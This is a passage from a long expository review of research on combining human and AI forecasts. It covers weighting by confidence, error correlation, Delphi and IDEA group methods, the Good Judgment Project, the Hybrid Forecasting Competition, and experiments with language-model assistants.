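Here x_H and x_M are the signed confidences of the human and the machine, β_H and β_M are their weights, and β₀ is a constant. Suppose the constant is 0, the human weight is 1 and the machine weight is 2. An expert chooses A with confidence 0.9 and the model chooses B with confidence 0.2. The sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which gives A a 62 percent chance, so the team sides with the expert. If the model's confidence in B were 0.8, the sum would be −0.7 and the chance of A would fall to 33 percent.

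Adding a person improved every team of one or more models. When Yáñez and colleagues set all confidences to 1, adding a person no longer gave a reliable improvement. In a team of two, this is because the member with the larger weight wins every disagreement when confidence doesn't vary, so the pair makes the same choices as that member alone (unless the constant changes the outcome).

The method needs each side to be right more often when it is more confident. The experts met this condition, since they were right 82 percent of the time when their confidence was in the top third of the scale and 63 percent when it was in the bottom third. The confidence does not have to be a correct probability, because the learned weight can shrink or stretch a member's whole scale. But no weight can fix confidence that is unrelated to accuracy. In a noisy image-recognition task by the same researchers, removing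 confidence made no difference to teams of people and machines.

Language models may fail this condition when they put their confidence into words. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence predicted when it would beat the existing forecast. Stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while the model's past record against that kind of forecast scored 0.68.

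A forecaster's probability already shows how confident they are. One way to use this is to average the forecasts' log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. Ben's 10 percent on Chinese youth unemployment has log-odds of −2.20, and the model's 60 percent has log-odds of 0.41. Averaging them gives 29 percent, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary mean. Ben's forecast counts for more because it is more extreme. Since the event happened, his overconfidence would have made the team's forecast worse.

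People can also contribute because their mistakes overlap less than the models' do. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) had models judge whether news headlines were real or altered, then combined their answers with ones collected earlier from people. This task, too, is recognition rather than forecasting. Abels and Lenaerts measured how often members of each group erred on the same headlines, with 0 for independent mistakes and values near 1 for shared ones. The average was 0.39 for people and 0.86 for models. Majority voting raised human accuracy from 55 to 61 percent and model accuracy from 61 to 65 percent.

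With simple averaging, small groups that mixed people with randomly chosen models did better than groups of people but worse than groups of models. As the groups grew, the mixed groups did better than both. Weights that varied with the subject of the headline improved the results further, because some people were reliable only on certain subjects. The same would hold for forecasts only if people's knowledge of particular subjects shows up in their probabilities, which this experiment did not test.

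### How far behind people can fall

The two conditions from the derivation also determine how much higher the worse side's Brier score can be than the better side's before including its forecasts no longer improves the average. The table shows these limits.

| Error correlation | Limit with an equal average | Limit with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% higher | 300% higher |
| 0.7 | 36% higher | 104% higher |
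| 0.8 | 23% higher | 56% higher |
| 0.9 | 11% higher | 23% higher |

The AIA Forecaster and the market imply a correlation of about 0.81, which suggests that the row for 0.8 is a reasonable guide. Top forecasters are now about as accurate as the best systems, so they are well within both limits. Taking a plain average of their forecasts and the systems' forecasts should therefore improve accuracy.

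Averaging is less likely to help when the human forecasts come from the general public. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the median of a public survey scored 0.145 and the AIA Forecaster 0.108, where lower is better, so the public's score was about 35 percent worse. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, an equal average would be about 5 percent worse than the system alone. Giving the public the best weight, about 14 percent, would improve the system's score by only about 1 percent, and an error in estimating the weights could easily cancel that gain.

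The possible gain from averaging may shrink as models improve. Peng and colleagues cite work by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, which found that more accurate models tend to agree more closely with human crowds. If the correlation between the model's errors and the public's rose to 0.9, and the public were 35 percent behind the model, giving the public's forecast any positive weight would no longer improve on the model's forecast alone.

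## What discussion does to the forecasts of human groups

A group's forecast after discussion, unlike an average, can fall outside the range of its members' first forecasts, because members can combine facts they held separately. It can also be further from the truth than the average of those first forecasts. Experiments since the 1950s have produced both results. Many of the tasks were estimates of facts the researchers could look up, such as the number of telephones in Africa. All the groups consisted only of people, so the results are evidence about the human members of a hybrid team but not about the team as a whole.

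### Three sources of gain

Pooling facts is the gain that averaging has most trouble imitating. Suppose three forecasters start at 50 percent, and each then learns a different, independent fact that by itself would justify 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent. If they tell one another what they know, the odds multiply:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3)³ = 12.7, or a probability of 93 percent

A formula could raise the average to 93 percent, but that would be right only if the three facts were different. If all three forecasters had read the same article, the correct answer would be 70 percent.

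Facts are often spread unevenly through a group. *A variational-autoencoder approach to solve the hidden profile task* describes a game in which teams of ten predicted rain from three equally informative indicators. Five members saw only the wind, three saw only the temperature and two saw only the humidity. A plain average of the ten opinions gives the wind half the weight and the humidity a fifth, although each should get a third.

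Discussion can also correct reasoning, such as when a member has misread the question. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to estimate future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, including the density of a starfish that eats coral. After discussion, two participants' estimates moved more than 20 starfish per two-minute survey closer to the truth. Australian marine scientists put the start of an outbreak at 0.22, so the original errors were very large. Improvements of that size usually came from clearing up ambiguous wording.

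The remaining source of gain is a shift of weight toward the better forecasters, which can happen without anyone learning anything about the event. On the question about Chinese youth unemployment, Ana, Ben and Carla said 5, 10 and 30 percent, with a mean of 15. Suppose that after seeing the mean, Ana and Ben move halfway toward it, while Carla moves only a tenth of the way. Their forecasts become 10, 12.5 and 28.5 percent, and the mean rises to 17. Carla's original forecast now has more weight because she moved less, and this improved the group's forecast because the event happened. If Ana had moved a tenth of the way and the other two halfway, the mean would have fallen to about 13.7.

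A finding that individuals forecast better after discussion doesn't show that their group does. If all three members move halfway toward 15 percent, the mean stays at 15, so the group's forecast doesn't change. But the members' average Brier score improves by about 0.009, whichever way the question resolves. This follows from the formula for averages in the previous section, because when people converge on an unchanged mean, their average score improves by exactly as much as their spread shrinks.

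### The Delphi method, round by round

The Delphi method collects anonymous estimates in rounds and tells the participants about the group's answers between rounds. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed it at the RAND Corporation. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the first experiment, from the early 1950s, in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360. The experiment showed that the estimates converged, but not whether they became more accurate, because nobody could check the true number.

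Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, explains the procedure with a question about the world's population in the year 2000.

1. Each expert gives an estimate and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4.
2. The organizers report the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. The experts may revise, and they give reasons. Those with low estimates cited birth control and growing prosperity, while those with high estimates cited medical advances and better farming.
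3. The organizers send round the new median and range with a summary of the reasons. The experts say which arguments they find unconvincing, and why.
4. The experts see the counterarguments and give a final estimate. The median of these is the group's answer.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) lists three problems with meetings. The person who talks most has a lot of influence, though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of what people say serves their own interests or the group's and has no bearing on the question. Members also feel pressure to conform. The Delphi design is meant to reduce all three problems by keeping members anonymous, passing feedback through the organizers, and calculating a median instead of having the group negotiate an answer.

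Dalkey compared the method with face-to-face discussion, using two groups of five graduate students and twenty almanac questions. The questionnaire group's median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus was closer on 7, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a second experiment, 23 people gave estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, and revised. They then talked in groups of two or three and revised again. The table shows how the accuracy of the group medians changed on the twenty questions.

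| Stage | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After anonymous feedback | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion that followed | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From first estimate to last | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Discussion moved the median away from the truth almost as often as toward it. The numbers are small, and these people had already seen the group's answers once, so they may have had little left to learn from talking. An early test on real forecasts is consistent with this. Dalkey reports that Robert Campbell had business students forecast 16 economic indices. Groups using Delphi were closer on 13 of them, and groups working however they liked were closer on 2. Campbell then had the groups discuss some of the indices face to face. The Delphi groups' answers got worse in 7 of 9 cases, while the other groups' answers improved in 6 of 9.

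None of this separates the effect of feedback from the effect of answering a second time. Brown describes a 1964 RAND experiment that did, using a control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing anyone else's answers. The control group's answers also converged, so some of the convergence did not need feedback. The Delphi group converged more sharply, but after two rounds it was no more accurate than the control group.

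The broadest summary is *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review by Gene Rowe and George Wright. Delphi groups beat simple statistical averages of individual estimates in 12 studies, lost in 2 and tied in 2. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in 5, lost in 1 and tied in 2. The comparison with statistical averages matters most here because those averages involve no discussion. But these counts don't show how large the wins were, and where the baseline was a panel's own first round, a second attempt could explain some of them. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and they warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ considerably from the original idea, for example in the panelists' expertise and the feedback they get. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), another RAND report, had gone much further and called conventional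 Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The later count of studies makes that verdict look too harsh, at least for questions with answers that researchers can check.

The content of the feedback seems to matter more than the number of rounds. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, tested two additions to the usual median and quartiles. Telling people their own percentile in the group did not help, but giving them a relevant fact produced a statistically significant improvement. The experimenters supplied the fact, so this was not a test of pooling members' knowledge, but it suggests that people gain more from relevant facts than from more detail about the group's estimates.

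There were also signs that weight shifted toward the people who knew more. In Dalkey's 1969 data, how far people moved between rounds depended both on how far they were from the group's median and on how far they were from the true answer, which nobody had told them. We would expect this if people who know more change their answers less.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Researchers linked to the University of Melbourne developed it as a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from specialists. IDEA keeps Delphi's rounds but lets members talk to each other.

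Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Each participant first looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and then a best estimate. Asking for the bounds first is meant to stop people from anchoring on their best estimate. Participants then see everyone's numbers, and a facilitator leads a discussion by email, on a message board or in person. Afterwards, each participant privately and anonymously gives a second estimate, and the organizers combine the second estimates by formula, often a plain average.

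In Delphi, participants exchange arguments only through the organizers, so two experts who understand a question differently may never find out. In IDEA, they can ask each other. This makes IDEA less anonymous, because people who defend an estimate in conversation tend to reveal that it is theirs. The loss of anonymity matters less because the second estimate is private, so a participant can voice agreement in the discussion and still record a different number. IDEA also doesn't seek consensus, which was one of Delphi's original aims.

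Hanea and colleagues used the protocol in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2011. About 150 people took part over four years, in groups of around ten, on 155 questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before. Those who wrote more comments and shared more sources also had better scores, which the researchers take as evidence that discussion helps. The reason may equally be that keen and well-informed people comment more. Convergence alone also improves individual scores, and Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that revised its forecasts without talking.

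In two studies, group forecasts generally became more accurate after discussion. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, which also used geopolitical questions, found that discussion made participants' errors modestly more alike, but better group accuracy made up for this loss of independence. In the reef study by Hemming and colleagues, 44 of the 58 people who completed both rounds changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate. Six of the eight groups improved and two got slightly worse. The typical group's error fell by about 13 percent, from 0.031 to 0.027 on the study's logarithmic scale.

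Calibration improved too. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time. The groups' ranges contained it 69 percent of the time before discussion and 77 percent afterwards. The ranges did not become wider, which is encouraging because a group can always capture the truth more often by giving wider ranges. But the result is based on 14 questions, and participants may have looked things up between rounds.

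### The Good Judgment Project's teams

The strongest evidence that teamwork helps forecasters comes from the group that won the same IARPA tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Barbara Mellers, Lyle Ungar and colleagues reported the tournament's first two years. They randomly assigned volunteers to forecast alone or in online teams of roughly 15 to 25, and gave some of the volunteers in each group a short training in probability. Random assignment kept good forecasters from choosing to join or avoid teams, which could have skewed the comparison.

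Team members knew one another by their online names. They could post links, share and explain their forecasts, and criticize other people's reasoning, but they did not have to agree. *Compromising improves forecasting* describes how the teams talked in an online forum while each member entered a forecast individually. Unlike IDEA, the experiment had no facilitator to run a first and second round. Members could change their forecasts as news came in, so the experiment tested months of working together rather than a single conversation.

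Teamwork improved calibration and resolution (the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones). Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events, and it found that working in a team was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with training, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

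This is good evidence that a person forecasts better inside a team than alone. It is much weaker evidence that a team beats the average of the same people's separate forecasts. Suppose, with invented scores, that people forecasting alone have an average Brier score of 0.20 and the average of their forecasts scores 0.16. A team member who ignored every argument and copied the average of the teammates' forecasts would then score 20 percent better than someone working alone. Averaging improves real forecasts too, so it must account for some of the 23 percent.

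The same point weakens Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone. ForecastBench took the median of their forecasts, which already provides much of the benefit that a forecaster working alone lacks. The panel missed only the further gain from discussion, which is probably well below 23 percent.

The project also put its top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, which did very well. Their record reflects both teamwork and the selection of accurate forecasters.

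### Why seeing others' estimates helps some groups and not others

*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, is the best-known warning against social influence. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them questions about Swiss geography and crime statistics. The students answered each question five times. Some saw nobody else's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw every answer. When students saw the average or every answer, their answers became more similar and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate.

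False confidence may be the worst effect of discussion for anyone who has to act on a group's forecast. In Dalkey's experiments, the average error rose in proportion to the spread of the first answers, so a wide spread was a sign that the error was likely to be large. After feedback, the spread shrank a great deal but the error shrank only a little. A decision-maker who sees only the final answers will then take the agreement as a sign of knowledge.

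Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). At a live event, 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that talked and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers, from twenty people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of answers people had first given alone.

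The two experiments differ in two ways. The students in Zurich saw numbers, while the crowd exchanged arguments. Navajas and colleagues also averaged the answers of several groups that had not heard each other. Answers within each group may become less varied, but one group's mistakes do not spread to the others, so averaging across groups can still cancel them.

Both of those studies used questions with known answers. Guillaume Dezecache and colleagues tested real forecasts, and the title of their 2022 paper gives the result: *Democratic Forecast: Small Groups Predict the Future Better than Individuals and Crowds*. Another test with open geopolitical questions, *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, put 193 people into groups of about 5 or about 25. Combining forecasts from several small, separate groups worked better than combining a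 similar number from large ones. Crowds therefore seem to forecast better when they stay divided into small groups.

Who sees whose estimates also matters within a group. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola tested this in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), with 1,360 people in online networks of 40. Participants estimated quantities, such as the calories in a photographed meal, and could revise their estimates after seeing the average answer of the people they were linked to, but they could not talk to each other. In some networks everyone had four neighbors, so influence was even, while in others everyone was linked to a single central person.

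In the even networks, the group's average became more accurate because people whose first estimates were good revised them less than people whose first estimates were poor. This moved the average toward the better estimates. In the centralized networks, the average moved toward the central person's first estimate, which helped only if that estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the true answer.

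If Ana, Ben and Carla start with forecasts of 5, 10 and 30 percent, their mean is 15. If Ben and Carla see only Ana's forecast and move halfway toward it, the mean drops to 10. If Ana and Ben instead see only Carla's and move halfway toward it, the mean rises to 22.5. The two results differ only because of whose forecast was shown, since the event and the group's knowledge of it are the same in both cases.

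Becker and colleagues' result explains only part of the conflict, because the Zurich groups had no central person and still did not become more accurate. A network with no central person removes one way for influence to do harm, but it improves accuracy only if the people who hold firm are the ones who are right. Perhaps few of the Zurich students knew enough about Swiss crime statistics to have reason to hold firm.

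### Whether the confident members are the accurate ones

In discussions, people hold firm mostly because they feel confident, and others defer to them mostly because of that confidence. In *Wise Teamwork* (2021), Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock studied this using 969 face-to-face discussions among 211 teams, which answered questions about distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate. It sometimes did, but at other times it made their answers less accurate than the average of their first answers.

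Discussion tended to help when the more accurate members were also the more confident ones, and was more likely to do harm when they were not. The researchers could measure this before anyone spoke. Silver and colleagues' explanation is that groups listen to their most confident members, whose knowledge therefore ends up in the answer.

There is little reason to expect that condition to hold automatically. Hanea and colleagues measured confidence by how narrow a person's ranges were, and found no dependable relation between confidence and accuracy among 53 IDEA participants who had each answered at least 20 questions. On the reef questions, self-rated expertise and years of experience did not predict accuracy either. Men gave narrower ranges than women, but men's ranges contained the truth 61 percent of the time and women's 81 percent, against a target of 80 percent.

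These comparisons are between people over many questions. Confidence can be a better guide to which of one person's answers are right. The neuroscientists who judged abstracts for Yáñez and colleagues were right far more often on the answers they felt sure of. People may therefore know fairly well which of their own answers are good, even if their confidence is a poor guide to which group member to trust. A facilitator could ask each member which questions they feel surest about, and give less attention to who sounds sure in general.

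### When the member everyone consults is a model

None of the experiments described above included a language model, so its likely effect on a group's discussion can only be inferred from how people influence one another. The most obvious danger is that the model takes the place of the central person in Becker's networks. If Ana, Ben and Carla each move halfway toward the model's 60 percent, they end at 32.5, 35 and 45 percent, and their mean rises from 15 to 37.5 percent. That would be a large improvement on this question, but on a question where the model is wrong, the same habit would move all three forecasts in the wrong direction.

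Delphi's anonymity does little to keep people's first estimates independent if they all consult the same model beforehand. Dividing people into small groups has the same problem, because the same model can influence every group. Organizers could ask people to record an estimate before consulting the model, but they can't enforce this when people work at home.

A model also writes fluent reasons for its forecast on every question, whereas a person who knows nothing about Chinese labor statistics will usually say so, or say little, and the others can discount that person's view. Tiwari and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was no better than chance at showing when the models would beat an existing forecast. If the group treats fluency as it treats human confidence, the condition that Silver and colleagues identified no longer holds. Dalkey's complaint about whoever talks most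 also applies, since no human member can produce text as fast as a model.

Adding a model could help or hurt a group's pooling of facts. A model with a search tool may bring in a fact that nobody else had, like the facts that Dalkey, Brown and Cochran gave their panels. But much of what it finds will be public, and some members will have read it already. In the rain game, a model that repeats known facts would be like a sixth person who sees the wind. The two people who see the humidity would then make up an even smaller share of the average, and they would have to speak up against an adviser that has already given the others a complete explanation.

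## Experiments in which forecasters consult a machine

People who can consult a machine before they forecast usually become more accurate, but on average they don't outperform the machine unless they were already better than it. The two main forecasting experiments are a 2019 tournament with statistical models and a 2023 study with a language model. In both, the person made the final forecast and nobody scored a revised forecast from the machine, so they test whether consulting the machine improves the person's forecast, but not whether discussion improves the machine's.

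### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

After the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, IARPA started a new one to find out whether machines could improve on human crowds. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the entries, a system called SAGE. Its main trial ran from April to November 2019, with 1,085 users and 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, flu cases and exchange rates. The users came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $20 a week for at least five forecasts.

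The competition's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts. SAGE randomly divided its own 547 users among three versions of its site. The first showed news articles and a chart of past data. The second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates a series from its past values. The third also let users switch models and change how much past data the model used. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. Users could read and answer one another's reasons in a comment thread, but the models gave no reasons and couldn't reply.

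SAGE then turned the forecasts on each question into one:

1. It kept the most recent 40 percent of the human forecasts and gave the older ones among them less weight.
2. It gave more weight to people with good records, people who updated often in small steps, and people who wrote longer reasons with sources.
3. It moved the combined forecast slightly toward 0 or 100 percent, because the average of many forecasts tends to be too cautious.
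4. It added the machine's forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as much as four on the others.

On the older Brier scale, which runs to 2, the best SAGE entry scored 0.3065 and the best entry based on the control group scored 0.3398. The improvement of about 10 percent matches the figure for the whole program on IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* page.

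Very little of this gain came from putting machine forecasts into the formula. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that applying SAGE's method of combining human forecasts to the control group alone would have produced 31 percent of the gain. Adding the forecasts of SAGE users brought the total to 97 percent, and adding machine forecasts produced the remaining 3 percent. The best entry used forecasts from both groups, so it drew on about twice as many people as the baseline. The models may also have influenced the human forecasts, because 357 of the 547 SAGE users could see a model's forecast on some questions. Still, a larger crowd and a better formula could explain much of the 10 percent gain.

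On only the questions that SAGE's strongest model covered, the combined forecast of people who had seen model forecasts had a Brier score 6 percent better than that of people who hadn't. Adding the model at the last step improved the score by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself. When the researchers deleted human forecasts at random, the combined forecast got worse, but less so if it included the models, so the models helped more when there were fewer human forecasts.

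### Who benefited from the models

The results for individual users depend on which part of the score distribution is compared. The table gives Brier scores that the researchers rescaled for each question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so hard and easy questions count equally. Lower scores are better, and a quarter of the scores were better than the figure in the last column.

| What users saw | Mean | Median | Best quarter |
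|---|---|---|---|
| No charts or models (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a model's forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts and adjustable models | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

On average, users with access to models did no better than the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that models helped only skilled forecasters, who know when to use them. On questions with charts, the best quarter of those who saw a model's forecast scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the control group.

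That reading is plausible, but the scores of people who saw a fixed model forecast were also the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.14 against 0.96 in the control group. A wider spread makes the best quarter look better and the worst quarter look worse, even if the spread is unrelated to skill. A stronger test would have used earlier questions to identify the skilled forecasters.

Training seems to have mattered more than the models. SAGE gave a random half of its users about 30 minutes of instruction in probability and how far to trust a model, while the others read popular articles about forecasting. The trained users did better by 0.56 standard deviations. The course covered both subjects, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from learning to use the models.

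The statistical models were slightly weaker than the best human-only combination on the 153 questions that allowed a comparison, partly because a few model forecasts were very bad. The models and the human combination also did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. These are good conditions for an average of the two to beat both, but the measured gain was small. Unlike SAGE's models, a current language model can answer any question, including the 221 for which SAGE had no model forecast to show.

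### An assistant that talks

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people a language model to talk to. On November 21, 2023, they asked participants from the research platform Prolific for numerical forecasts on six questions that would resolve at the end of the year. After exclusions, 991 participants remained. They preregistered their main analyses by publishing the plan in advance.

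Each participant had to exchange at least one message with an assistant. Two groups used GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, without internet access. In one group, the model was instructed to work as a superforecaster would, by starting from how often similar things have happened, adjusting for the details of the case, weighing arguments on both sides and giving a range. In the other, it was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used DaVinci-003, a much weaker model that was instructed not to forecast.

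Each forecast's error was its distance from the true value, divided by the control group's standard deviation on that question. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the well-instructed assistant (24 percent lower) and 0.64 with the badly instructed one (28 percent lower). The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant.

Schoenegger and colleagues also had each assistant forecast without a user. The table lists those forecasts beside the average errors of the people who used the assistants.

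| Question | Good assistant's own answer | Bad assistant's own answer | Error, control | Error, good assistant | Error, bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Sea arrivals in Europe | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
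| Commercial flights in operation | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The good assistant's answer was closer to the truth than the bad assistant's on all six questions, but its users were more accurate than the bad assistant's users on only three. On the number of flights, the bad assistant's answer was 46 percent too high, yet its users had the smallest error of any group. People were evidently not just copying the assistants' answers. A single direct answer may also differ from the answers users got in conversation, since the same model can give different answers to the same question.

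The bitcoin question distorts the overall result. Many participants seem to have confused the network's computing rate with the price of a bitcoin, which is a far smaller number. The median forecast of the bad assistant's users was five orders of magnitude higher than the others', and closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant's users had errors 41 percent smaller than the control group's, the bad assistant's users had errors 29 percent smaller, and the difference between the assistants became statistically significant. The researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, but the apparent confusion is a decent reason to exclude it.

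### What a helpful bad adviser leaves open

Even with the bitcoin question excluded, an assistant built to give bad advice helped participants a good deal. One reason may be that the instructions changed the model's reasoning but not its knowledge, so a participant with no idea how many aircraft fly on a given day could still learn the rough number from it. Schoenegger and colleagues put more emphasis on the conversation, which made people think about numbers and uncertainty. If they are right, part of the gain comes from deliberation, and better advice would add less than one might expect.

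The experiment can't separate these explanations because the control assistant was weaker than the other two and, unlike them, gave no forecasts. To separate them, researchers would need one group that talks to a strong model that gives no forecasts, and another that sees the model's forecasts without talking to it. Xu and colleagues also criticize the study in their survey for not isolating the mechanism.

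The study also had no group without an assistant. The researchers wanted everyone to put in similar effort, and they feared that people with no website to open would rush through the questions. The 24 to 28 percent is therefore a gain over people with a poor assistant. The researchers concede that assistants could even make people less accurate than they would be with none, though they think this unlikely.

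The study also did not score the assistant alone as a baseline. The direct answers in the table show how far the model was from the truth, but the study never put them on the same scale as the human errors. It therefore shows an improvement over the control group, but not whether people and the model together predict better than either alone.

To test whether a shared assistant damages the wisdom of the crowd, the researchers took each group's median forecast and averaged its error over the questions. The effect on groups depends heavily on the bitcoin question.

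| Error of the group's median | Control | Good assistant | Bad assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Without the bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

They conclude that the assistants did not consistently harm the crowd. But if the exclusion is justified for the 41 percent figure, it is justified here too, and with it the bad assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error. Its users were individually more accurate than the control group (0.47 against 0.67) but collectively much less accurate, probably because their errors tended to be in the same direction, while the control group's larger errors canceled out more.

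Less skilled forecasters did not benefit more than skilled ones, whereas studies of customer support and writing have found that AI assistance helps less skilled workers more. This evidence is weak because the experiment measured skill with three short questions, and in the control group the people classed as skilled were not reliably more accurate on the six main questions. The experiment was therefore unlikely to detect a difference in benefit between skill levels even if there was one.

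### Which side is stronger

Neither experiment cleanly compared people using a machine with both people alone and the machine alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured the performance of all three. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to detecting fake reviews, and most of the AI systems were not language models.

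On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74 percent of people working alone. Against whichever side was better in each experiment, the combinations lost by 0.23 standard deviations. (These are average sizes of effects, not counts of wins, and the experiments varied enormously.)

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 but still beat the people by 0.74. The combination therefore improved most on people alone in the cases where the AI alone would have been more accurate.

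In over 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment with two tasks in which the interface was the same and the AI was 73 percent accurate on both. People identified birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so on that task they would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers.

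Combining people and machines may work somewhat better in forecasting. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, such as whether a review was real or fake, and could not give an answer in between. Forecasters can choose a forecast between their own and the machine's, but to gain from this they have to move by about the right amount on every question, and people don't usually treat advice that way.

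Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, has described doing worse than an algorithm because he adjusted its forecasts. *Philip Tetlock on messing with the algorithm* (Collins, 2018) quotes his account from a podcast interview. In the second year of the earlier IARPA tournament, he competed as a forecaster with access to an algorithm that combined the best or most recent human forecasts and made the result more extreme. He often accepted its forecasts when he was short of time and adjusted them when he thought they were wrong. He finished in about 35th place, but would have come second among the superforecasters if he had submitted the algorithm's forecasts unchanged.

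This is one man's recollection, and a small difference in scores may separate second place from 35th. The algorithm was built from human forecasts, so the story doesn't show a machine beating people. It does show how much adjustments can hurt the results of even someone who knows the research.

A wrong adjustment worsens the expected Brier score more than a right adjustment of the same size improves it. Suppose the algorithm's forecast is always 10 points away from the best possible probability, and Tetlock moves it by 10 points but has to guess the direction. If he guesses right, his expected score improves by 0.01. If he guesses wrong, he is now 20 points away and his expected score worsens by 0.03. He therefore has to be right 75 percent of the time to break even. Adjustments of 5 points are safer because he has to be right only 62.5 percent of the time. On questions where the algorithm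 already gave the best possible probability, any adjustment worsens his expected score.

### Experiments with newer models

GPT-4 Turbo is now three years old. The Forecasting Research Institute finds that some newer systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, and these systems are well ahead of the public. Most people who consult one are therefore worse forecasters than the system. In the meta-analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two.

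The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, suggests that people and AI together still do worse than the better of the two alone. The estimated difference is −0.35, based on only 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 when eight outliers are removed. In an exploratory analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but when a forecaster consults a model, both usually answer the whole question.

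No one seems to have repeated the assistant experiment with a 2025 or 2026 model on a comparable scale. *Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, comes closest in size. It reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. This suggests that consulting a chatbot can lead to worse forecasts than talking to colleagues, but the experiment covered only one share price, and the optimistic forecasts might have been more accurate if Nvidia had risen more.

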